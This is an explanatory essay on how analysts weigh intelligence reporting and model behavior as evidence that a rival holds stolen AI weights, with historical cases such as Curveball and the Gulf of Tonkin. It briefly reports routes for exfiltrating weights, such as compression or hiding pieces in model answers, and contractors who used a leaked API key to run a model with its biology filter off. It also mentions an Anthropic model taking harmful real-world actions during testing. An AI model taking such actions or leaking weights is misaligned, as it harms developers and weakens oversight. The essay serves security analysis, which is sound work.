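# Weighing intelligence reporting against behavioral evidence that a rival holds stolen AI weights

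## What stolen weights are and what evidence of them would have to show

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is, for most purposes, a very large set of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights, over months and on thousands of specialized chips, until its answers are good enough to sell. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell answers from their best models but don't release the weights, and the industry calls such models closed.

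A government or the company that made the model (the developer) may suspect that a foreign company or state (the rival) has a stolen copy of such a file. Sometimes the suspicion starts with a secret source, such as an agent inside the rival or an intercepted message. Sometimes it starts with something any customer could notice, such as the rival's model improving much faster than anyone expected or giving answers that seem oddly familiar. Secret reporting and observed behavior can be misleading in different ways. They also tend to bear on different claims, and much of the difficulty is working out which claim a given piece of evidence supports.

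### What a thief gets that a customer does not

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the weights file of a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes stealing it "non-trivial but possible". One consumer hard drive can hold that much. Sending four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours. At a hundredth of that speed, which is easier to hide, it takes a little over five weeks.

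Customers never handle the weights file; they usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a question and get back an answer. The developer can log the question, refuse it, charge for it or close the account. Someone who has the weights avoids these controls and can also retrain the model, for instance to remove its safeguards. Toner pointed out that the thief also skips the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that stolen weights work immediately, whereas stolen know-how often takes a lot of further effort to use (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). The thief still needs chips and does not get the developer's next model.

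An incident at Anthropic shows how unauthorized access to a model differs from having a copy of its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password for software, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no filter blocking dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had taken weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model after Anthropic closed the flaw.

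### Why the developer may not know

A developer could often find out whether several terabytes of data had left its facilities, but some thefts would be hard to detect. Developers routinely move weights between data centers, so a large transfer is not suspicious in itself, and an intruder can send the file in small pieces or disguise it as ordinary traffic. An insider with a drive may not need the network at all. Mahmood warned that intruders could take weights without detection "for extended periods", and that insiders could cover up the evidence. An intruder with administrator privileges may be able to edit the logs directly.

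Detection also depends on whether anyone checks the records. Anthropic learned of the contractors from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office described another lapse from 2026, which did not involve theft, in which an Anthropic model took harmful real-world actions during testing. Anthropic says the earliest such incident went unnoticed for about three months, even though it had the test transcripts, until it began reviewing them two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

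An unexplained transfer of the right size to an unknown address is strong evidence that a copy of the weights left the company. If the logs show no such transfer, that is only weak evidence that no copy left, and how weak depends on what the company recorded and how long it kept the records.

### Thefts on the public record

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model. The U.S. government's formal accusations are instead about harvesting models' answers. A White House memorandum of April 2026, which the think tank CNAS (2026) quotes, accuses entities mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names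 six companies.

Toner lists three thefts from AI companies that involved methods, hardware secrets or data rather than weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips and the data centers that run them. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. The Mercor theft is still relevant because the stolen data was about as large as a frontier model's weights.

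Intruders have also come close without stealing anything. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how a three-man team from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026. The break-in was part of security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). States are trying too. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs.

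Some people go further and say that weights have already been stolen. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe nation-states regularly steal them, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) draws on the same report. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone, as saying that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis". These three accounts are not independent, because they all come from one firm reporting what unnamed insiders believe. The insiders may be right, but nobody has published evidence that would let an outsider check.

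There is better evidence on how exposed the companies are. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, sets out five levels of security. A company at the top level should withstand an operation on which a leading state spends years and up to $1 billion. More than two years later, the leading companies are far below that level. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report of December 2026 that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, which may be enough against criminals but probably not against a capable state. Anthropic conceded in August that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated state-backed hackers. These weaknesses make a theft more plausible, but they are not evidence that one has happened.

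### Possession, derivation and distillation

People use the word "theft" loosely in public debate. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributing part of China's progress to "theft via distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to those outputs but not to the weights, and Toner said explicitly that it cannot capture a model wholesale. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. When a competitor distills a developer's model without permission, the developer has a grievance, but the competitor has not obtained the weights.

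The most important distinction in this subject is between possession and derivation. Possession means that the rival has a usable copy of the weights, whether or not it ever runs them. Derivation means that someone made a particular model by copying or modifying another model's weights.

If a rival's model derives from weights that the developer never released, then whoever built it had the file, although they may have bought it from the thieves. But having the file doesn't imply that any of the rival's products derive from it, since a rival could hold the weights for years and sell only models of its own making. It could even distill a new model from the stolen copy on its own machines. That model would have new weights, so it would not derive from the stolen ones in the strict sense, and the developer's records would contain no suspicious queries.

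Behavioral evidence and intelligence reporting therefore often cannot substitute for each other. Comparing two models' answers can help show that one was derived from the other, but it is nearly useless for finding a copy that no product uses. An agent who has seen the file on a rival's server can help show that the rival has the weights, but may not know what its engineers did with them.

### Six explanations and their traces

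When a rival releases a surprisingly good model, or an informant accuses it of theft, at least six explanations are worth considering. Several can be true of the same company at once.

If a rival's product is built on stolen weights, its model should resemble the developer's even in unusual behaviors where unrelated models differ, unless someone has worked to disguise it. A company that trained its own model can usually point to the chips, staff and weaker earlier models behind it, and the rival should be missing some of these. The theft may also have left traces at the developer, and someone at the rival will know where the weights came from.

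The rival may also hold the weights without deploying them publicly. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete on price, so it would make no money from selling access to a stolen model, except perhaps a very efficient one that the public could not already use. Such a thief might prefer to use the model quietly for hacking or surveillance, or just to study it. The rival's products would then show nothing unusual. Any traces would be in the developer's network records, the rival's internal communications and the memories of the people involved, most of which only an intelligence service can reach.

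The clearest traces of distillation are the large numbers of systematic queries the developer receives. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Later campaigns involved millions of exchanges and went through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity, so the developer may see the traffic without knowing who is behind it. The resulting model can behave like the original in some ways, but it has its own weights and can differ in size and design.

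Stolen methods or training data are harder to detect from outside. Toner noted that a valuable training secret may be a single sentence, and researchers often take such secrets with them when they change employers. The rival would still have to train its own model and would still need chips, though perhaps fewer than expected. If it stole data, its model might share peculiar errors with the original because both learned from the same examples. Copied documents, hiring records and careless talk are better evidence of these thefts. Ding, for example, boasted in a Chinese chat group about experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

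A fifth possibility is that the rival has no comparable model at all, and its product secretly passes each question to the developer's own model and returns the answer. The match would be almost perfect because the developer's model would be producing the answers. Services that could do this already exist. NSA, CISA and FBI describe a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around American companies' geographic restrictions. This explanation is easy to test. The developer can put an unusual question to the rival's product and search its own logs for the same words a moment later. If the product is passing questions through, it should also fail when the developer's service does. And if the rival publishes its weights and the model runs on a computer with no internet connection, pass-through cannot explain that model's answers.

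Finally, the rival may have developed the model independently. That should leave a long trail of chip purchases, failed experiments, technical papers and intermediate versions. Mahmood doubts that independent development explains much of China's progress, because Chinese models have steadily trailed American ones by about seven months, a pattern that distillation would produce. Toner considers Chinese researchers innovative and thinks it a mistake to make policy as if theft alone explained their advances. The steady lag seems weak evidence for either distillation or independent development, because companies that read the same papers and learn from each American release what is possible might also follow at a roughly constant distance. It is also poor evidence of stolen weights, since a rival that obtained them would more likely close the gap suddenly.

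### Priors and likelihood ratios

Nearly every trace in this list fits more than one explanation, so an analyst needs a prior and a likelihood ratio to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before counting the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if another is. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

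In a hypothetical example, an analyst considers 100 suspicious models. Ten derive from the developer's stolen weights, 30 come from companies that distilled the developer's model without stealing anything, and 60 are unrelated to it. The prior probability that a model derives from stolen weights is therefore 10%, or odds of 1:9. The analyst then tests whether each model's answers match the developer's. Nine of the 10 derived models match, as do 24 of the 30 distilled models and 3 of the 60 unrelated ones. That is 90% of the derived models and 30% of the rest (27 of 90), so the likelihood ratio of a match is 3. A match therefore raises the odds to 3:9, or a probability of 25%, which is also the share of matching models that derive from stolen weights (9 of 36).

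Distillation accounts for 24 of the 27 false leads. Suppose the developer had never let an outsider query the model, so that nobody could have distilled it without stealing it first. The thirty distilled cases drop out, leaving 12 models that match, 9 of which derive from stolen weights. A match now means a 75% chance that the weights were stolen. The test is the same, but its likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 18 because distillation no longer offers another explanation for a match.

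Nobody has a well-founded prior to replace the invented 10%. The companies' weak defenses and the obvious value of the weights are reasons to raise it. The lack of any confirmed case is a reason to lower it, though not by much, because a careful thief leaves little to confirm and a government that learned of a theft through an agent would have good reason to keep quiet. Reasonable analysts could start at 1% or at 30%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the 1% to about 3% and the 30% to about 56%.

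## What human sources can report and how they mislead

### From the source to the analyst

Analysts have usually never met the human sources whose reports they read. Suppose an engineer at the rival tells a case officer, the intelligence officer who handles the source, about a stolen model. The case officer writes up the meeting, perhaps in translation, and headquarters removes the engineer's name before sending the report to analysts. If the engineer was repeating a colleague's story, it passed through both the engineer and the case officer before reaching analysts, and either may have misunderstood it.

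Intelligence services try to validate a source, which means checking the person as well as the story. They ask whether the source could have seen what they describe or only heard about it, whether the source's earlier reports proved accurate, and why the source is talking. People who want money or a visa can still tell the truth, but they have a reason to keep the story interesting.

A source's good record on one subject is a poor guide to their reliability on another if their access is different. Two sources supplied about two-thirds of the reports on Iraq that British intelligence circulated in 2002. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, one of them was accurate on some key issues, but on weapons stocks could only pass on what contacts in Baghdad said. The other also had a good record, but was now quoting a new and untested informant.

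Checking a source is hardest where the other side's security service watches everyone, because officers can't question the source for hours. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, gives four methods that still work in such places. A service can ask its own agents inside the opposing service about the source, judge how valuable the source's information is, compare that information with other sources' reports, and look at how the case began. How it began matters because a walk-in, someone who approaches a service unasked, may be a genuine volunteer or bait. The CIA faced this problem in 1995, when a walk-in brought it a document on American warheads. Anonymous insiders, like the one in the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, are even harder to check, because nobody can confirm that they had any access.

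### What a person may know

A person inside the rival can reveal that it holds a copy of the weights that it isn't using in any product. They may also know who ordered the theft and whether the copy is meant for hacking, research or sale.

The Cipher Brief's *The Enduring Value of HUMINT in Countering Russia and China* gives an example from outside AI. A U.S. intelligence source with access to the Russian leadership's plans enabled U.S. agencies to conclude that Putin was personally behind an alleged interference operation. After the CIA took the source out of Russia in 2017, it reportedly lost its insight into Putin's inner circle, and technical collection could not readily replace it.

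Few people at the rival would know both how the weights were stolen and how they were used. An engineer who runs the copied model may not know how the company got it, and the hacker who took it may never learn what the company did with it. An official who approved the operation might know its purpose but be unable to tell a weights file from design documents. An intelligence service would probably need two or three sources to establish what was taken, how it was taken and how it was used, and often it doesn't have even one.

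### Fabrication and the Curveball case

One well-documented fabricator is an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), he was telling a foreign intelligence service in early 2000 that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants. That service passed his claims to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence arm, which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

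The foreign service refused to let American officers question Curveball. The commission describes one American who met him before the war, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA who went in May 2000 to look for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had earlier said that Americans couldn't meet him because he spoke none.

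Nobody at the Defense HUMINT Service tried to validate Curveball, the source who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. Its officials regarded the service as a "conduit" and left validation to analysts, who had little to work from but his reports and found them detailed and technically plausible. In a December 2000 paper, the intelligence agencies still attributed the claim to a single source and cautioned that they could not confirm it. In their joint estimate of October 2002, they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, though their evidence for the mobile plants still came mainly from Curveball.

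The estimate credited multiple sources, and three people besides Curveball had described mobile facilities, each in a single report. One later recanted. Another came through an Iraqi exile group, and the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice in May 2002 calling this source a fabricator. But it never recalled the original report, which analysts began using again two months later. Satellite images also seemed to support Curveball, because they showed buildings where he had said they were. One CIA officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work.

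There were many warnings about Curveball. In early 2001 the foreign intelligence service handling him called him "out of control" and could not find him. That year two services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the path the mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts discounted the wall, speculating that Iraq had built it to deceive them. In April 2002 another service said that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, and that autumn a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer argued against relying on him, but the weapons analyst who defended him prevailed. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's account at the United Nations in February 2003. Senior officials later disagreed about which warnings had reached them.

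After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew all his reporting. The CIA thought he had probably lied to get permanent asylum.

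The commission also blamed the analysts' assumptions. The analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 war and were determined not to do so again, so they took fruitless searches as a sign of good hiding. An analyst convinced that China must have stolen American weights could make the same mistake by treating a failed search for a copy as evidence of concealment. The search then couldn't test the belief, because the analyst would take either result as support for it.

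A source could fairly easily invent a story about stolen weights, since so much about the leading models is public or has leaked. Expert readers can sometimes spot details taken from elsewhere. The BBC's *Chilcot report* recounts that in September 2002 the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said it was on the edge of "a significant breakthrough" because of a new source. One report from that source described chemical agents in glass spheres. Within weeks someone pointed out that chemical weapons don't normally use glass containers, but that they do in the film *The Rock*. MI6 withdrew the reporting in July 2003, after the Iraq war had begun.

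### Circular reporting

Several reports can also agree because they all go back to one person. Suppose an engineer at the rival tells a friend that the company holds stolen weights. The friend tells an American diplomat, the engineer tells a journalist, and an allied service hears the story from someone who read the article. An analyst then has three reports marked with different origins. Each service hides its sources' names, so the analyst may be unable to tell that all three came from the same engineer.

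Several reports raise the probability much less if they share a source. For example, an analyst might start with a 10% probability that the rival holds the weights, or odds of 1:9, and receive three reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by 3 three times, which gives 27:9, or 75%. If all three came from one engineer, the analyst can multiply only once, which gives 3:9, or 25%.

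The foreign service that criticized Curveball's behavior in April 2002 was still inclined to believe much of what he said, but its opinion was not separate evidence because it was receiving the same man's reports. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, and Curveball looked at photographs and identified parts that matched the plants he had described. The CIA had already presented the trailers as proof of Iraq's biological weapons program when investigators concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* notes that he also influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. One CIA analyst told the commission that confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested largely on confidence about its biological ones.

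To catch circular reporting, someone with access to the sources' names has to trace each report back to the person who first made the claim. Asking each source when they first heard the claim, and from whom, also helps. If several reports contain the same unusual mistake, they probably have a common origin.

### Sources sent by the other side

A hostile service can send a false volunteer who mostly tells the truth. In June 1985 CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold the KGB, the Soviet security service, the identities of more than a dozen Soviets spying for the United States. Their arrests threatened to expose Ames, so the KGB needed to give the CIA another explanation for them. According to Orleans, KGB officer Aleksandr Zhomov approached the CIA's Moscow chief on a night train in May 1987 and offered to spy.

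Zhomov warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers, and they then appeared. He also gave the CIA an accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested, but falsely said that skillful surveillance and careless CIA work had exposed them. CIA officers had come to believe that the KGB never used its own staff as bait, and Ames had probably told the KGB about this belief. Zhomov controlled when and how he met the CIA, so it could not question him at length. Some CIA officers doubted him throughout, but the agency gave up on him only in July 1990, after he failed to use an escape route it had arranged.

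*Observations on Double Agent*, a CIA article, describes the Soviet services as willing to give up valuable information to make an important double agent believable. A rival with stolen weights could similarly send a false volunteer to hand over a genuine sample of the file. The volunteer might claim that hackers had taken it, when in fact it was copied by an employee who still worked for the developer. The sample would prove that a theft had happened, and the story would keep investigators away from the thief. A rival that had stolen nothing might instead use a false volunteer to provoke a mistaken public accusation.

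Treating every volunteer as a plant is also a mistake, because some are genuine. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence until 1974, believed that nearly all Soviet volunteers were under KGB control. Burton Gerber, another CIA officer, reviewed cases that Angleton had condemned and found that most were likely genuine. Partly because of Zhomov's reports, the CIA later discarded information from a Russian volunteer who was telling the truth.

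### The Farewell dossier

In the best-known case of a human source revealing stolen technology, the source was right. Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, recalls that in the 1970s he and a few other American officials suspected a large Soviet effort to steal Western technology but could not document it. They had only anecdotes, such as one about a Soviet visitor to Boeing who wore adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The officials who set intelligence priorities answered that there was no evidence of a grand design.

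The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer whom French intelligence called Farewell. Vetrov evaluated the technology that the KGB's collectors brought in. He photographed about 4,000 documents, which showed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted. They also identified more than 200 of its officers abroad and contained over 100 leads to the people those officers had recruited. According to Weiss, the KGB had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection goals.

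Vetrov had nearly everything that Curveball lacked. He worked with the stolen material himself and brought documents that others could examine. The French also knew something of his past. Oleson (2024) mentions in *Farewell Dossier* that a Frenchman connected to France's counterespionage service had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris.

Vetrov's information also did enormous damage to the KGB, because Western governments used it to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. The KGB seems unlikely to have accepted such losses to plant one agent. Zhomov, by contrast, mostly betrayed agents already under arrest and volunteers who were fake. Even so, President Mitterrand of France came to suspect in 1985 that Vetrov had been a CIA plant meant to test French loyalty, and fired the head of the French service over it.

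The same comparison would help in assessing a source who reports on stolen weights. A rival loses little when a source says only that it has the weights, particularly if people already suspect this, but far more when the source names the employee who took them or the server that holds them.

### An employee says "we have their model"

An honest source with good access can still mislead people who don't understand the subject. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert looked at pictures of the German V-2 and said it could not be a rocket, because he knew only solid-fuel rockets and the V-2 burned liquid fuel. A case officer who knows little about AI could make a similar mistake by writing down "weights" when the source said "model".

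If an employee of the rival says, "We have their model," the statement could be true, or at least sincere, under any of the six explanations for the rival's surprisingly good model.

| What has happened | What the employee may mean | A useful question |
|---|---|---|
| The rival built a product on stolen weights | "Our product is a modified copy of theirs" | Which team modified it, and what did it change? |
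| The rival holds stolen weights but sells nothing based on them | "There is a copy on one of our servers" | Who can use it, and for what? |
| The rival distilled the model | "We trained ours on its answers" | How did you collect the answers, and how many? |
| The rival stole methods or data | "We have their design documents" | Did you still have to train a model yourselves? |
| The rival's product passes questions to the developer | "We can use it whenever we like" | Does it work without an internet connection? |
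| The rival developed its own model | "Ours is as good as theirs" | What is theirs about it? |

An innocent explanation is also possible. Some developers of closed models, including Google and OpenAI, have released the weights of other, weaker models, and the employee may have downloaded one of those.

Distillation is an especially likely explanation at some companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) relays American agencies' claim that distillation is central to how the six firms build their models. One firm allegedly extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. That firm's engineers might well say that they had Claude, as might someone who had only gained unauthorized access to it.

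The sentence alone is therefore weak evidence. If an employee is twice as likely to say it at a company with stolen weights as at one without them, hearing it raises a prior of 10% to only about 18%. The case officer's next questions matter much more, and they should be open. If the officer asks "Does it have 120 layers?", a fabricator learns what to say and a planted source learns what the developer's model looks like.

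File size is an easy first check. Two trillion weights at two bytes each take up four terabytes. A compressed copy might be half that size or less, and a snapshot saved during training can be several times larger, so an unexpected figure doesn't refute the claim. A rough figure does little to confirm it, because Toner's public testimony already puts such files at several terabytes. An exact size in bytes that matches the developer's unpublished figure would be much better evidence.

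The source may also know the architecture, meaning how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Developers of closed models generally keep this secret, and someone who only distilled the model would not need to know it. But a thief who took design documents without the weights would also know it, and a former employee of the developer might. People can also learn internal names without having the weights. Project code names often reach the press, though the labels on individual blocks of weights in the file are less likely to.

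The most convincing evidence a source could bring is a sample of the weights. The developer can search its own file for the same run of numbers. Even if someone inventing the numbers could guess each one correctly a tenth of the time, the chance of getting 100 in a row right would be 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. A file of two trillion weights has about two trillion places where the run could begin, so the chance of a match anywhere in it would be about 2 in 10<sup>88</sup>. If the rival has retrained its copy, the numbers will have shifted, but they should usually remain much closer to the original than they would be by chance.

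A matching sample proves that someone copied part of the file. It doesn't prove that the rival has the rest, or that the source got the sample from the rival. The developer could test for the rest by picking 20 places in the file at random and asking the source for the numbers there. If the rival held only 80% of the file, the source would have about a 1% chance of finding all 20. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire file, would be easier to smuggle out. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and a thief might have found the hash in the developer's records without copying the file.

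This is dangerous for the source, because opening the file may leave an entry in the rival's logs and a request for 20 particular places in it would be hard to explain to a suspicious colleague. A genuine source might reasonably refuse because of these risks, and a fabricator could cite the same risks to avoid the request.

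## What intercepted communications can show and how they are misread

An intelligence service that can read the rival's messages or files itself doesn't have to ask an insider to take such risks. Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications, network traffic or penetrated computers. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects most of it. How much it can establish about stolen weights depends largely on where the agency collects it.

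### Traffic, messages and files

An agency that monitors an internet cable might see four terabytes leave one of the developer's data centers for an unfamiliar server. Encryption usually hides the contents, so the agency learns only how much data moved, when, and between which addresses. The data could be weights, a backup, or training data like the four terabytes that hackers took from Mercor. The developer may be able to tell if its storage logs show which file a machine was reading at the time. Logs showing that it was the weights would establish a loss, but not who has them now, because thieves can send data through a rented server in another country.

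The size of a transfer helps distinguish stolen weights from distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. A token is roughly four bytes of English text, so even ten billion tokens would take up about 40 gigabytes, or about 1% of the size of a four-terabyte weights file.

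A thief can also make the transfer look smaller by compressing the weights first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in the model's own answers over months or years. Even at ten gigabytes a day, four terabytes of weights would take 400 days to send, and by then the model might not be worth much.

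Messages between people at the rival show what those people believe, or what they want each other to believe. An engineer who writes "we have Claude's weights" may be repeating office gossip or trying to calm an impatient boss. The wording can also be ambiguous. The Chinese word *canshu*, like the English "parameters", can refer to a model's weights or to its settings. Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so a short fragment may leave it unclear whether the writer has the file or hopes to get it. Routine messages are often better evidence, because someone in accounting who asks which team should pay to store the file, or an engineer who complains that it won't load, is unlikely to be boasting.

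The best signals intelligence on possession would come from inside the rival's network. Such access reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures to North Korea. An agency that finds a suspicious file has to look inside it, because an engineer might name a distilled model after the model it imitates. The agency can pick places in the file and ask the developer to check the numbers there, a test that would be very dangerous for a human source. It has to trust the developer, since the request reveals that it has access to the rival's computers. The server's logs may also record which programs loaded the file.

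### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

Misread intercepts helped draw the United States deeper into the Vietnam War. In a 2001 study for a classified journal, NSA historian Robert Hanyok worked out what had gone wrong. NSA did not release the study until 2005. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, quotes a New York Times report that senior officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

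On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. American listening stations had intercepted the boats' orders and warned the ship, which was hit by only one bullet. Two days later, the *Maddox* was back off North Vietnam with another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. At 6:15 p.m., a Marine listening station at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, warned of a possible operation against both ships that night.

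According to Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, the intercepted message told three boats to prepare for "military operations" and did not mention the destroyers or an attack. The Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" can also mean a long movement, such as a voyage. The intercept was only the first part of a longer message, and nobody had intercepted the rest. A Navy station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, read the same words as an instruction to refuel a boat damaged on 2 August. San Miguel gave its report a lower priority, and the report went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

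The destroyers' crews were expecting an attack. When their radars showed what looked like approaching boats, they opened fire at about 9:40 p.m. Over the next two hours, the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at perhaps 13 supposed attackers. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. The sonar operators kept reporting torpedoes, but the officers eventually realized that most of the sounds came from their own ships' sharp turns. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, soon told Washington that the action left "many doubts". Just as the firing began, Phu Bai had reported that one of the boats in its warning was about to be towed for repairs. Hanyok found that all three boats spent the night on salvage work.

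President Johnson had approved air strikes by 2 p.m. Washington time, but he wanted confirmation of the attack. At 2:33 p.m. NSA issued a translation that seemed to provide it. In this version, a North Vietnamese naval unit reported shooting down two planes and added that "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". Late that afternoon Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and the military chiefs settled on five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from this translation. American planes bombed North Vietnam within hours, and Congress soon passed the resolution that Johnson used to widen the war.

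NSA's translation was badly wrong. It had "two ships" where San Miguel's version had "two comrades". NSA also apparently joined two separate messages. The first probably described the planes and casualties of 2 August. In the second, sent minutes later under its own number, observers said they had seen enemy aircraft fall into the sea. Hanyok thinks they had seen American flares and illumination shells.

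The timing did not fit either. The North Vietnamese had the first message ready to send at 10:42 p.m., about an hour after the firing began and almost an hour before it ended. Someone had to write and encrypt it before then, so it can hardly have been a report on the finished battle. NSA's translation did not highlight these times. One linguist recalled that the analysts were unsure which fight the message was about, and Hanyok compares their decision to a coin toss.

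### What NSA left out

NSA continued to defend the claim that North Vietnam had attacked on 4 August. Hanyok identified 59 signals intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack. NSA's official chronology, finished that October, used only six, all of which could suggest that North Vietnam was planning to fight. The other 53 covered the salvage work, a warning to a North Vietnamese ship to avoid the Americans, and signs that the North Vietnamese had lost track of the destroyers. No official review used another message, in which a North Vietnamese naval unit summarized the recent fighting and described clashes on 2 and 5 August but none on the 4th.

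Some of the evidence that NSA did use was fragments. A summary of 6 August quoted an intercept as "Khoai had met the enemy" (Khoai was probably the torpedo boats' commander). The original was an instruction about what one boat should do when it met the enemy. NSA also had to explain how the boats in the first warning could have attacked while under repair, and suggested that other boats had come from the base at Quang Khe. The boats stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculated that to arrive in time they would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, 58% above their top speed.

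On 2 August the Americans intercepted position reports, attack orders and some radio talk between boats. Hanyok's strongest argument is that they intercepted nothing of the kind from any attacking force on the night of 4 August. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, accepted that there had been no attack but objected that the lack of intercepts could not prove it.

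Giles is right that they could not prove it, but silence can still be strong evidence when the listeners would probably have heard something. If they would have picked up such traffic in nine out of ten real attacks, hearing nothing is ten times more probable when there was no attack. The same reasoning applies to a rival suspected of holding stolen weights. If an agency has read the rival's engineers' messages for a year and seen them discuss every other model they run, their silence about a stolen one is some evidence that they don't have it, although they might well discuss that one more carefully. If the agency can see only encrypted traffic, finding no mention of a stolen model is almost no evidence.

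The two men also disagree about motive. Hanyok thinks NSA staff deliberately selected reports to support the claim that an attack had happened, though he believes they were sincere in that claim and explained away what didn't fit. Giles answers that customers across the government received all the reporting, and that the staff told them about the doubt over "comrades". Giles also describes the chronology as an internal history, but Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, points out that its covering memorandum does not describe it that way. The chronology came too late to affect the bombing, but NSA later drew on it to answer congressional inquiries. The original Vietnamese text is missing, so nobody can now check the disputed words.

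Giles makes a better case for the first warning. Most captains would rather get a false alarm than no alarm, and the ships had come under attack two days earlier. But officials then treated the same guess as support for a bombing raid, which needed much better evidence than a warning did.

Selection is an even bigger danger now that an agency can search enormous numbers of messages. Suppose one innocent message in a million reads like a confession that the writer's company stole a model. A search of 50 million innocent messages would turn up about 50 like that. An analyst who puts the six most incriminating in a report could make an honest company look guilty. The reader needs to know how many messages the agency searched and what the others said.

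### Venona

American codebreakers had much more success with Soviet telegrams from the Second World War. On 1 February 1943 the U.S. Army began studying thousands of encrypted telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad, a project later called Venona. Soviet clerks turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad. This method is unbreakable if each page of the pad is used only once, but the factory that made the pads had reused some pages.

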